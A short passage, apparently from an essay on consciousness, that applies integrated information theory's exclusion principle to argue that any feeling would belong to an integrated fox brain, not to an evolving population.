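It is also unclear what would do the feeling. Evolution is a process, like digestion, so the candidate would have to be a population or the living world. Under integrated information theory, a system counts as a single whole only if it is more integrated than any smaller or larger system that overlaps with it. A fox's brain is almost certainly more integrated than the foxes and rabbits scattered across a valley. So under the theory, any feeling would probably belong to the fox, not to the evolving population around it.
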